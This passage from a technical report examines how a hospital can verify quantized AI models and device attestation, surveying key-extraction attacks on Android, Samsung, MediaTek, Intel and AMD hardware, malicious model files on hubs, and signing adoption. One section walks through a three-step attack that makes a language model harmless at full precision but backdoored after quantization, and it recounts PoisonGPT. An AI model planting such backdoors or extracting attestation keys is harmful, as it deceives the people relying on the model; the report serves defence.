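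If the hospital holds the signed original, it is simpler for its server to quantize the model and sign the result for the bedside devices. This takes about as much calculation as checking someone else's file once, and it doesn't require reproducing another computer's rounding. Re-derivation is more useful to people who can't convert a model themselves, because one rebuilder can check a file for all of them.

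### Checking only a sample

A rebuilder could save work by re-deriving only some of the superblocks. The publisher would commit to the file with the root of a Merkle tree, and the rebuilder would request random superblocks with their proofs. If an attacker has altered m of N superblocks and the rebuilder checks k, the probability of missing all the altered ones follows the same formula as a single round of AttestLLM's random layer checks. To reach a fixed probability of detection, k must be on the order of N/m, so the rebuilder has to check more superblocks when fewer have been altered.

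The clinic's model has about 31 million superblocks. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model's internal dimension is 4,096, so the row of weights for one token fills 16 superblocks. To have a 95% chance of finding an alteration confined to that row, the rebuilder would have to check about 5.3 million superblocks, or 17% of the model. Each proof needs 25 hashes, or about 800 bytes. If the publisher sends every proof separately, they total 4.3 GB, almost the size of the quantized file. Combining the proofs would reduce the total, but the rebuilder also has to authenticate the original weights, which means downloading all 16 GB if the developer signed only one hash of the whole original. To have the same chance of finding a single altered superblock, the rebuilder would have to check 95% of the model. Liu and Tsai conclude that full re-derivation is preferable whenever it is possible.

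### Running the quantizer in a TEE

The publisher could instead quantize the model in a TEE and release the signed evidence, as with the PAL*M prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues. Nobody then has to reproduce the bytes, so contraction and unusual compiler settings no longer matter. The method also suits quantization on GPUs, where exact repetition may be impossible. It could also cover the calibration file, if that were computed inside the TEE.

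However, the publisher needs suitable hardware and must produce the evidence during quantization. A TEE cannot supply evidence for files that already exist, whereas anyone can re-derive an old file if its inputs are public and its environment is known. The hospital would also have to trust the hardware maker and the quantizer program itself, because attestation shows only which program ran. Reproducible builds help the hospital judge the program. If independent developers compile the same source code and get a program with the same hash, the measurement in the evidence can be traced to source code that people can inspect.

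Liu and Tsai treat TEEs as a fallback when re-derivation fails. The two methods also work well together for a new release from a cooperative publisher, because the TEE's evidence is available immediately and later re-derivation does not depend on the security of the hardware.

### Models that become harmful when quantized

Both methods assume that the source model is harmless. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. In their scenario, an honest third party quantizes it with unmodified software. The attack has three steps:

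1. The attacker trains the model to behave harmfully and quantizes it to see which codes result.
2. For each weight, the attacker notes the interval between its exact value and the value that the runtime would reconstruct from the code.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but lets each weight move only within its interval. The weights that largely determine the scales stay fixed.

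In the example above, a weight of 0.113 had the code 8, which stands for 0.10. The attacker can move the weight anywhere between 0.10 and 0.113 without changing its code, as long as the scale and minimum stay the same. Each change is tiny, but together they are enough to remove the harmful behaviour from the full-precision model. Quantization brings the behaviour back because most of the codes are unchanged. Some codes do change, because the scales can shift slightly during training.

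The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write insecure code once it was quantized to the Q4_K_M format. At full precision, 99.9% of its code samples passed a security scan, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After quantization, only 20.0% passed. In another test, the quantized model mentioned McDonald's in 86.9% of its answers, compared with 0.6% at full precision. General knowledge scores fell by only about one percentage point. With a single prepared model, the attack could also work in nine k-quant formats, though usually with somewhat less success.

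Such a model would pass every check described so far. The developer's signature on the original would be genuine, re-derivation would reproduce the quantized file exactly because nobody tampered with the conversion, and a TEE would correctly confirm that conversion. Liu and Tsai state that their protocol does not cover this attack. They briefly tried the published attack code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working attack. That failure is weak evidence against the results on three larger models, because they trained one small model for only a few hundred steps.

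Adding random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the attack. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, a small amount restored the security of the code written by Llama 3.1 8B, while ten times as much noticeably reduced the model's general abilities. The right amount varied between models, and the researchers had to find it by experiment. Noise would also prevent others from re-deriving the compressed file unless the publisher recorded exactly how the noise was generated.

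The hospital should therefore run its clinical tests on the 4.9 GB file that the bedside devices will use, since good results from the full-precision model are weak evidence that this attack is absent. The tests could reveal behaviour as frequent as the McDonald's answers but would probably miss a fault that appears only with one rare drug, so the hospital still has to consider who trained the model.

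## How attestation keys, chips and model files have been attacked

Clinical tests of the 4.9 GB file help the hospital only if the bedside device runs that file. Proving that it does depends on an attestation key that nobody can copy out of the hardware, and some Android phones' attestation keys have leaked.

### Factory keys that leaked

For years, manufacturers installed the attestation keys of Android phones at the factory, in a package called a keybox. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, many phones keep the keybox in ordinary storage, encrypted so that only that phone's secure hardware can open it, which makes a copy useless on another phone. However, the installation code commonly has a test mode that accepts unencrypted private keys. If a manufacturer or supplier uses unencrypted keys in phones it sells, anyone who extracts the keybox can install it on other devices. Google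 forbids this in certified phones, but it cannot fully automate the check and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits.

A phone with an unlocked bootloader should report the boot state "Unverified". Attestation relies on only protected hardware being able to sign, and a copied key breaks that guarantee. With one, the phone's owner can present a certificate that describes a phone in the "Verified" state. The verifier does not detect the forgery, because the signature is valid, the chain ends at Google's root certificate and the challenge is correct.

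A-SIT Plus expects the main users to be people who modify their own phones. It argues that phishing is cheaper for criminals who spread malware widely, because they would otherwise need a steady supply of keys that Google has not yet revoked and servers to connect infected phones to those keys. It gives no cost figures, and the argument has little bearing on someone who wants to forge one clinic's notes and needs only one key.

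### Why revocation lags

Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates, but it has to learn of a leak before it can revoke the affected certificates. According to Android Developers, it learns of leaks from analysis of attestation data, keys posted on social media or other public sites, and reports from security researchers. Google then usually updates the list within several days. It may wait longer if the affected phones can receive new keys securely, and it also considers how many phones a revocation would affect.

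To meet a privacy rule, manufacturers put the same attestation key into many phones. If each phone had its own long-lived key, apps could use it to track the phone. Revoking a shared key makes every phone in the batch fail attestation, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

Traders sell working keyboxes online. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys in wide circulation typically last from a few days to a couple of weeks, and it doubts sellers who promise months or years. But Google is much less likely to notice a key that an attacker uses against only one hospital. Pinning each device's key in the hospital's own register, as GrapheneOS recommends, is a better defence against this attack than Google's revocation list. An attacker with a copied factory key can vouch for a false device, but cannot sign with the key of a device that the hospital has already registered.

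### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's long-term answer is Remote Key Provisioning, which removes the private attestation key from the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the process:

1. The phone's secure hardware generates a unique key pair. The manufacturer collects only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the phone first goes online, it generates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with the private key from step 1.
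3. Google's servers check the signature and return certificates, which the phone assigns to apps as they request attestations.
4. The phone asks for new certificates when the old ones run out or expire, generally after no more than two months.

Manufacturers hold no secret that could leak, and Google can refuse certificates to phones running software it knows is compromised. Each app gets a different key, so apps cannot compare keys to track a phone, and Google can revoke a key without affecting other phones. The scheme requires a connection, however, so a bedside device that stayed offline for more than two months could not obtain a currently valid attestation for a new key.

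The change has taken longer than Google planned. Bires announced that the scheme would become mandatory with Android 13. According to Android Developers, it was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 have to rely on it alone. A-SIT Plus dates the requirement to Android 15. Many phones in use will keep their factory keys until their owners replace the phones.

In 2026 Google also changed the root certificate. According to Android Developers, the new root uses an ECDSA P-384 key, a type of elliptic-curve key, instead of the older RSA key. It began signing certificate chains on 1 February, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning were due to use only the new root by 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for administrators of company phones, confirms that the switch took place and that verifiers with only the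 old root now reject most modern phones. Google plans to add a key that uses ML-DSA, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers.

Phones with factory keys still use the old root, so a service open to the public has to accept both roots. The hospital buys its own devices, so it could choose models that use the new root and remove the old one from its verifier. The verifier would then reject every leaked factory key, including those Google has not discovered.

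### Samsung's secure world

Attackers can also extract a key from a phone after the factory has installed it securely. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) examined the program that manages keys in the secure world of Samsung's Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21. This program encrypts each app's key with a secret in the chip and stores the encrypted copy in Android's file system. Only the secure world should be able to decrypt it.

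The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits. The stream depends on the secret and on a number called the initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same secret. If it does, two encrypted values C1 and C2 contain the same stream, and adding them bit by bit removes it:

C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2

P1 and P2 are the original data, and ⊕ is the addition. Anyone who knows P1 can calculate P2. The Galaxy S9 allowed such repetition. The S10, S20 and S21 normally added fresh randomness, but the researchers could make them use an older format without it. They estimate that the attacks affected about 100 million phones. The S20 and S21 were vulnerable even though they also had a separate secure chip, but the S8 was not.

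An attacker needed enough control of Android to read the encrypted files and communicate with the secure world, but didn't need control of the kernel or physical access. Shakevsky and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on phones with modified software, but argue that malware could do the same on unmodified phones. Samsung rated both flaws high severity. It fixed the S9 flaw in August 2021 by removing the option to choose the IV, and removed the old format from the newer models in October.

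On the clinic's device, such a flaw would let malware copy the key that signs notes and use it on any computer. The key's certificate would be genuine and the hospital would have registered the key, so neither revocation nor pinning would reveal forged notes. Shakevsky and colleagues blame the manufacturers' secret, proprietary designs and call for open standards with proven security. The verified designs for microcontrollers and realms are steps in that direction, but they cover other hardware.

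### Two different attacks on MediaTek phones

Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, has reported two weaknesses in phones with MediaTek processors. Both involve the Dimensity 7300 chip, but MediaTek has repaired only one of them.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025), published in December 2025, concerns the chip's boot ROM, the code in read-only memory that starts first. The researchers opened a phone, removed its main board and disturbed the processor with an electromagnetic pulse while the boot ROM was checking a command. They gained control at the chip's highest privilege level, above Android and the secure world. Between 0.1% and 1% of the pulses succeeded, at about one attempt per second. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

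1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the success rate. The attacker reaches a 95% chance after about 5 minutes if p is 1% and after about 50 minutes if it is 0.1%.

An attacker who controls the boot ROM's execution defeats the root of trust, on which every later measurement depends. The attacker can submit the genuine bootloader's measurement and then start different software, so the chain of measurements would look correct. Restarting the device ends this control, because the pulse used to gain it does not alter the code, but any secret extracted during the attack remains compromised.

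MediaTek cannot fix the boot ROM with an update because the code is built into the chip. The company informed the affected phone makers, but told Ledger that electromagnetic attacks are out of scope for a chip for consumer products. Ledger concludes that sensitive keys belong in a separate secure chip. Ledger sells products built on that principle, but Android's "StrongBox" level is based on the same reasoning.

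The second flaw is a programming error in the preloader, the program that the boot ROM starts. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-20435. TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* gives a different number, CVE-2025-20435.

*Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Ledger connected a switched-off Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke its basic security within 45 seconds, without opening the phone. The team recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets. According to TechRadar, the attack retrieves the phone's root cryptographic keys before Android starts. It affects phones with a MediaTek processor and Trustonic's TEE, which are about one in four Android phones.

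MediaTek describes the flaw more modestly, saying it could allow identifiers unique to the device to be read, and rates its severity as medium. Its bulletin lists 35 chips and reports no known attacks when it was published. Phone makers received the patches about two months earlier, on 5 January according to TechRadar. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20435* gives the flaw a score of 4.6 out of 10 and lists Yocto, a system for building embedded Linux, as well as Android. The flaw may therefore also matter for gateways and medical devices, whose makers often deliver updates slowly.

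Ledger's demonstration targeted wallets, not attestation keys. However, an attacker who obtains the secret that encrypts a phone's keybox can decrypt a stolen copy that would normally be useless.

### Memory attacks on servers and edge boxes

Some clinics may prefer one larger computer in a cupboard to many bedside devices. If it has an Intel Xeon or AMD EPYC processor, the clinic can run the model in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. These processors encrypt the protected memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the connection between processor and memory cannot read the data but can tell when a value recurs at an address.

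Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this with a small circuit board inserted between the memory module and its slot. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 using second-hand parts. They also controlled the server's operating system. By observing which encrypted table entries the processor read while it calculated a single signature, they recovered the Intel-certified key that a server uses to authenticate its own attestation keys.

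The server was fully up to date, and Intel's verification reported that it was. With the extracted key, the researchers could sign false evidence for any program on any processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes and affects every processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable.

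On AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key of a program in a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. Some press coverage makes a broader claim; for example, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the attack defeats the latest protections of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. For NVIDIA, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, which worked because they could already forge Intel's part of the evidence.

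Intel and AMD consider attacks on the memory connection out of scope, and Intel has said that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's SGX for consumer PCs resisted this type of attack because it encrypted data differently on every write. Intel discontinued that version, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* describes a robust hardware fix as unrealistic in 2026.

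The findings therefore apply directly to edge boxes with these server processors. Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers designed the technology for data centres, where the operator guards the machines. A clinic cupboard usually lacks that protection. The Arm-based bedside device is no safer, because TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption.

The result also weakens the hardware evidence that Chantasantitam and colleagues propose for quantized files. A dishonest publisher that owns the server could extract the key and sign a false statement about any file. The evidence remains useful if the conversion ran in a data centre whose operator has no reason to help the publisher.

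*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the secret seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, so excluding physical attackers from the threat model would not rule it out. The researchers exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the chip's security processor. A second flaw, in the access controls of the chip's fuses, let them obtain the seed.

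In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two Intel SGX root keys, including the one that enables remote attestation. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* argues that other layers of SGX's design keep it secure, but suggests extra precautions for users with very little tolerance for risk.

### Whether physical attacks scale

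Manufacturers often reply that physical attacks cannot threaten millions of users because each device takes time and skill to attack. This is sound when the attacker gains only the data on that device. Ledger's electromagnetic attack requires dismantling each phone, and the USB attack requires possession of it. Both still threaten the owner of a lost phone, but neither can be used against a whole country's phones.

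The argument fails when the attacker extracts a key that others can use. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes the WireTap researchers, who developed a related attack on SGX servers, as saying that extracted attestation keys let anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware. The attacker does the physical work once, and the key can then be copied without effort.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What works on other machines afterwards |
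|---|---|---|
| Leaked Android factory key | A copied file | The key, until Google revokes it |
| Samsung key extraction | Partial control of Android on each phone | That phone's app keys |
| Pulse on the Dimensity 7300 | The opened phone, laboratory equipment, minutes to an hour | Any secret the attacker extracts; Ledger showed control of the phone itself |
| MediaTek preloader flaw | The phone, a USB cable, under a minute | That phone's root keys and data |
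| TEE.fail on Intel | The opened server, control of its operating system, equipment for under $1,000 | A key that signs false evidence for any processor |

The damage an attacker can do with a copied key depends on which machines the verifier accepts. Suppose the hospital has 200 edge boxes with Intel processors and accepts any machine with valid Intel evidence. An attacker could buy one such machine, extract its key at home and forge notes from all 200 locations. If the hospital accepts only the 200 machines it has registered, the attacker has to extract a key from one of them and can use it to forge notes only from that machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list for machines in physically secure places, along with proof that a machine is in a trusted data centre.

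Registration makes the manufacturers' argument largely true again, but attacking each device may still take little time and effort. Two hundred phones at 45 seconds each would take two and a half hours, plus the time to get at them. A cleaner or a visitor could attack one. The hospital would have to treat any device that has been missing as compromised and register it again with new keys. If the device relies on a secret that its hardware never changes, the hospital would have to replace the device.

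### Malicious files on public hubs

Attackers can distribute an altered model through a model hub without touching a device. PoisonGPT, an early demonstration from 2023, was a copy of the open language model GPT-J-6B, edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise behave almost normally. Its makers uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which differs by one letter from EleutherAI, the group that had released the original. A virus scanner would not detect the change because it was in the model's weights.

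Other attackers hide ordinary malware in the model file. Many older models use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python executes while loading it, so loading the weights may start a malicious program. Hugging Face scans for dangerous instructions, but scanners can miss them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose compressed pickle files the scanner had not flagged. When loaded, they opened a connection to the attacker's computer.

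GGUF does not execute code in this way, but the trojans Düzgün found show that an attacker can still hide malware in a GGUF file. Malware can also be in a separate file alongside the weights, like the script in the May 2026 imitation of OpenAI's model.

The following table groups these cases, along with the two rounds of the attack on ultralytics and two laboratory attacks, by the check that would have caught them. Some appear more than once.

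| Check | Cases it would have caught | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | PoisonGPT; the imitation of OpenAI's model; a doctored chat template in a copied model | The original publisher signs all its files, and the user accepts only that publisher's identity |
| Provenance record | Second round of the ultralytics attack | The user refuses packages that lack a record |
| File scanning | Malware in pickle files; the trojans in GGUF files; the script in the imitation repository | The scanner recognizes the technique |
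| Attestation | Any of these files, if it replaces an approved one on the device | The hospital took its reference value from the genuine file |
| None of these | First round of the ultralytics attack; models that turn harmful when quantized | – |

A signature helps only if the condition in the third column is met. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed their model with a valid certificate for their own account, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the signer's identity by eye might not have helped either, because a one-letter difference is easy to overlook in an identity, as it is in a name. The hospital should therefore store the expected identity in the loader's configuration, so that nobody has to compare names at each download.

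Scanning and signing can each catch attacks that the other misses. A scanner can find a trojan from an unknown publisher, whose signature would mean nothing to the user, while checking a signature reveals changed weights that a scanner would not flag. Neither would necessarily have stopped the first round of the ultralytics attack, but comparing the package with the public source could have exposed it.

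Attestation would not expose a malicious file that the hospital had approved by mistake. But once somebody identifies the file as malicious, the hospital can search the stored attestation evidence for its hash, find every device that loaded it and review the notes from that period.

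## How far attestation and model signing are used today

Attestation and signatures protect only the people and services that check them. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) measured how many phone apps do so by searching 125,421 Android apps, downloaded from a research archive in April 2025, for two Google services. SafetyNet, introduced in 2017, gave an app's server a signed statement on whether the phone was genuine and unmodified. Google launched its successor, Play Integrity, in 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025.

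### How Play Integrity produces a verdict

With Play Integrity, Google evaluates the phone's evidence, so the developer does not have to check certificate chains. Suppose the bedside device runs Android and the hospital's app sends a note to the record server. According to Google's *Make a standard API request*, a standard request works as follows:

1. The app contacts the service in advance. Google Play stores part of the attestation information on the device, which makes later requests faster.
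2. When the note is ready, the app hashes everything that matters in the request, such as the note and the patient's number. It asks for a token and supplies this request hash.
3. Google Play returns a signed and encrypted token, which the app sends to the hospital's server along with the note.
4. The server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts and verifies it and sends back the verdict.
5. The server hashes the note it received and compares the result with the request hash in the verdict. It also checks the app's name and the time of the request before it decides whether to accept the note.

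The request hash ties the verdict to one note. Without it, the token would cover only the device, and someone who intercepted it could attach a different note. To prevent replay, Google returns an empty verdict if a server tries to decrypt the same token repeatedly. In the older "classic" request, the server supplies a nonce instead, and Google reassesses the device each time, which takes longer.

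Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes the five parts of a verdict, which cover the request, the app, the device, the user's licence for the app and, optionally, other software on the phone. The part on the device contains one or more labels:

| Label | Meaning on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY | The device passes basic checks. Its bootloader may be unlocked and Google may not have certified it, but its attestation root must come from Google. |
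| MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY | The device is genuine and certified. Its hardware proves that the bootloader is locked and that it loaded a certified manufacturer's system. |
| MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY | The same, and all parts of the system have had a security update within the last year. |

On Android 12 and earlier, a phone can receive the strong label without a recent update. The hardware-backed labels depend on attestation keys, so leaked keys also weaken the verdicts.

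A verdict has no field for a model. Its app section shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed. This covers a small model inside the app, but not a 4.9 GB file that the app downloads later. The app could add the model's hash to the data it hashes for the request, but Google would simply return whatever value the app supplied.

### What the search of Android apps found

MacDonald and Herwig first built test apps that used SafetyNet, Play Integrity or neither. They compiled each app with and without obfuscation, which makes a program harder to read, and noted which pieces of text remained in the compiled apps. They searched the downloaded apps for these traces, then turned those with traces of Play Integrity back into readable code to see which part called the service.

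| Category | Apps | Neither service | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity, with or without SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (at least a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

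About 90% of apps reference neither SafetyNet nor Play Integrity. The share that is protected is smaller than the remaining 10%, because outside the popular group most of these apps reference only SafetyNet, which no longer works. Of the 12,847 banking apps, 1,326 reference SafetyNet or Play Integrity, but only 321 reference Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the rest of those 1,326 either never relied on SafetyNet for anything essential or let users continue when the check fails.

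Developers have been slow to replace SafetyNet. MacDonald and Herwig examined all available versions of the 814 government apps and found that nine had moved to Play Integrity, seven had dropped SafetyNet without a replacement, and 90 still referenced only SafetyNet. More than half of the apps had not been updated in over two and a half years.

Many developers may not have chosen Play Integrity deliberately. Of the 6,281 apps with code that calls the service, 98% have such code in a third-party library, and only 142 call it solely from the developer's own code. Firebase Authentication, Google's login library, contains such code in 3,880 apps. The paper's introduction states that most references are solely in third-party packages, but by its detailed counts this is true of only 1,721 apps (27%), and most apps have calls in both places. Such a library mainly protects its maker's servers, and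 the app benefits only if the library guards something important, such as the login.

Banking apps that don't use Play Integrity do not seem to compensate with other defences. Root detection, which looks for signs that someone has taken full control of the operating system, appears in 86.0% of the banking apps that use Play Integrity and in 51.6% of those that don't.

A search of stored code cannot show whether an app requests a verdict when it runs, or whether a server ever refuses a user because of one. In 1,042 apps, the Play Integrity library was present but no code called it. The search also did not look for direct use of Android's key attestation or for the services of manufacturers such as Samsung, so the 89.7% of banking apps without SafetyNet or Play Integrity may include some that use another method. The banking category includes only apps whose technical names contain the word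 "bank", so many banks are missing.

MacDonald and Herwig's sample covers apps in general and does not separate out those that run AI models, so their figures are weak evidence about AI apps. The figures do show that developers of sensitive services often leave out attestation even when the platform offers it ready-made.

### Which model hubs sign

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which describes NGC as the first major hub to do so. The signatures use the OMS format, and the catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI recommends also signing them at the end of training.

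The signature is NVIDIA's even if another company developed the model, as with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. A successful check proves that NVIDIA published these files, but the hospital would have to trust NVIDIA to have published the same files Meta released.

Hugging Face leaves signing to the people who upload models. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how an uploader can sign a commit, a recorded set of changes to a repository, with a personal key. If the uploader has registered the public key, the commit receives a "Verified" badge. The signature is stronger evidence of who made the commit than the author's name on an unsigned commit, which anyone can fill in. Some companies sign their own releases. In October 2025, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face, and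 IBM signs its Granite models.

Since June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload models from an automated build system without storing an access token there (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This would have removed the kind of weakness behind the second round of the ultralytics attack, which used an old token. The mechanism identifies the build system to Hugging Face but does not give the person who downloads the model a signature to check.

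Kaggle, Google's platform for datasets and models, has tested a more automatic method. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and shows users whether the signature is valid. Publishers do not have to learn a new tool. The case study describes signing as integrated into Kaggle in one place and as an experiment in another, so it is weak evidence that ordinary uploads are signed today. The prototype would also sign an impostor's uploads, so users would still have to check the account name.

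### How many models are signed

There appears to be no published count of OMS signatures across the public hubs. Liu and Tsai's audit of GGUF repositories tested whether files could be rebuilt, not whether they were signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signatures over whole releases as rare on open hubs, but this is a general judgement, not a measurement.

The closest figure is older and concerns signed commits on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted 2.02 million commits in 2023 to openly accessible models with at least five commits. About 1,240 of these commits (0.1%) were signed. Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 of all the commits. The study could not determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share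 them. The OMS format did not exist at the time, so the figures do not show how many models are signed now.

The same study found a much higher signing rate on Maven Central, the main index of Java packages, which has required signatures since 2005. In 2023, 97.1% of files there had a signature, and 72.9% of those signatures were valid. On Docker Hub, which distributes packaged programs and supports signing without requiring it, the signing rate was 1.0%. News of attacks made little difference to signing in the registries studied, and even the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest on a software supplier, had no discernible effect.

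This suggests that requiring signatures on Hugging Face would achieve more than warnings. However, Java developers and model publishers differ in other ways, and the study had to assume that people use the registries similarly. It also found that, where signing was optional, a project that had signed once was about 40 times as likely as others to sign its later files. The researchers think the initial effort deters projects from signing, which is an argument for automatic signing, as in Kaggle's prototype. The pattern could also arise because publishers who care about security sign repeatedly.

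Most published models lack even an unsigned record of their origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% list the model they are based on and 7.1% list their training datasets. Some of the models that list no base model were trained from scratch. Uploaders fill in these entries themselves, so the entries can be wrong.

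### What loaders check by default

The OpenSSF project behind OMS recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it to make another model. In practice, users often have to do the last steps themselves. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged inference software, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums. To verify NVIDIA's signature, an administrator has to separately find the exact model version in NIM's configuration, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the model-signing library.

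Only the signature identifies the publisher, and users following NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate for checking it from the same online service that provides the catalogue. A hospital would have to obtain the certificate once through a trusted channel and keep its own copy to protect itself against a break-in at that service. NVIDIA also signs the catalogue's container images, which package the runtime, and these signatures need to be checked separately before deployment.

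The hashes in Ollama's library do not identify the publisher either. The library listed the hash of the malicious file that Cornelißen found, so a matching hash would only have confirmed that the user had downloaded the trojan intact. The runtimes that Fogel and colleagues tested also executed doctored chat templates, so the hospital should not rely on llama.cpp to check who published a model.

### Models built into phones, PCs and boards

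Phone and PC makers increasingly supply models with the operating system. A manufacturer can check the signature on its own model each time the system installs or loads it. This protects the user, but an outsider learns about the check only if the device includes the result in the evidence it sends.

On Android, attestation covers a model if the manufacturer stores it in a partition that Verified Boot protects, but not if the model is downloaded separately later. Apple's App Attest service certifies that a key belongs to a genuine copy of an app on a genuine Apple device, but it does not identify a model. A Windows PC can send TPM measurements, which cover a model only if some program has added the model's hash to them.

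NVIDIA's Jetson boards give the device's builder more control. Vandenberghe and colleagues still had to build their own signature check for a Jetson board, and their design sends no evidence to an outside party.

### Whose interests attestation serves

Attestation lets a service refuse a device because of the software its owner has chosen, and the GrapheneOS project objects to Play Integrity for this reason. The MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY label requires a certified manufacturer's system, so apps that require the label shut out GrapheneOS users. The project keeps a list of these apps. It argues that GrapheneOS preserves and strengthens Android's security model, and that the exclusion serves Google's business interests because what the system lacks is a licence for Google's mobile services. It also claims that Play Integrity still accepts some low-quality phones whose hardware attestation is broken.

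GrapheneOS has an interest in the outcome, and its claim to be more secure than the permitted systems is its own assessment. But Google's definition of the label supports part of the criticism, because the label requires a certified system and would exclude an uncertified one however secure it was. Uncertified devices can get the basic label, but phones with an unlocked bootloader can too, which makes it of little use to a bank.

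Google presents Play Integrity as a defence against fraud and abuse. Its *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises developers to check for risky apps on the phone as close as possible to the action they want to protect, so that scammers cannot work around the check. Google also gives the example of a game server checking whether someone altered a player's score on the way. According to MacDonald and Herwig, Google has suggested that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use. Part of that difference may come from other defences, which the banking apps with Play Integrity also used more often. A bank that relies on Google's label also does not have to judge the security of every Android variant itself.

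GrapheneOS proposes a middle course based on the boot state and the hash of the starting key in Android's attestation certificate:

1. The service checks the certificate chain, as for any attested key.
2. If the boot state is "Verified", it accepts the manufacturer's system.
3. If the state is "SelfSigned", it accepts the device only if the key's hash is on its list of approved systems.

GrapheneOS publishes its hashes in a signed file with 21 entries, one for each supported Google phone or tablet. The file includes only devices that receive proper security updates. It has a timestamp, so a service can reject an older copy that an attacker supplies. Services can still use Play Integrity for phones that are too old for hardware attestation or implement it badly. The method needs no Google server except for the list of revoked keys, so it also works when Play Integrity is unavailable.

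Under this compromise, the decision about which systems to accept moves from Google to each service, which has to maintain the list. The service still depends on Google's root certificate to recognize genuine hardware. People who compile their own version of Android remain excluded unless the service adds their key.

Governments face the same choice when they issue digital identities. In its guidelines for the country's EU identity wallet, Germany's interior ministry (BMI) requires the wallet's server to use classic Play Integrity requests, citing privacy. It also tells developers to retrieve the matching keys from Google's console, which should let the server decrypt the verdicts itself instead of sending each one to Google. Whether someone running GrapheneOS can use such a wallet depends on which verdict labels the server requires.

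The conflict hardly arises for the clinic's bedside devices, because the hospital owns them and runs the verifier. If the hospital asked patients to send readings from their own phones, it would have to decide which operating systems to accept. Hardware attestation with a list of approved keys would let it accept a secure alternative operating system while still checking the phones.

### What law and official guidance require

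The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its full security requirements from 11 December 2027. These include protecting programs, data and configuration against changes the user has not authorized, distributing updates securely and drawing up a software bill of materials.

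The Act does not prescribe attestation or model signing. A manufacturer could protect a model file with secure boot and a loader that checks signatures, but it may choose another method. The Act's reference to the user's authorization also bears on the dispute over control, because it makes a change legitimate if the user permits it, not the manufacturer. If the bedside computer counts as a medical device, the EU's separate rules for medical devices apply instead. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is also exempt, so the Act would probably not require a volunteer who uploads a quantized model to sign it.

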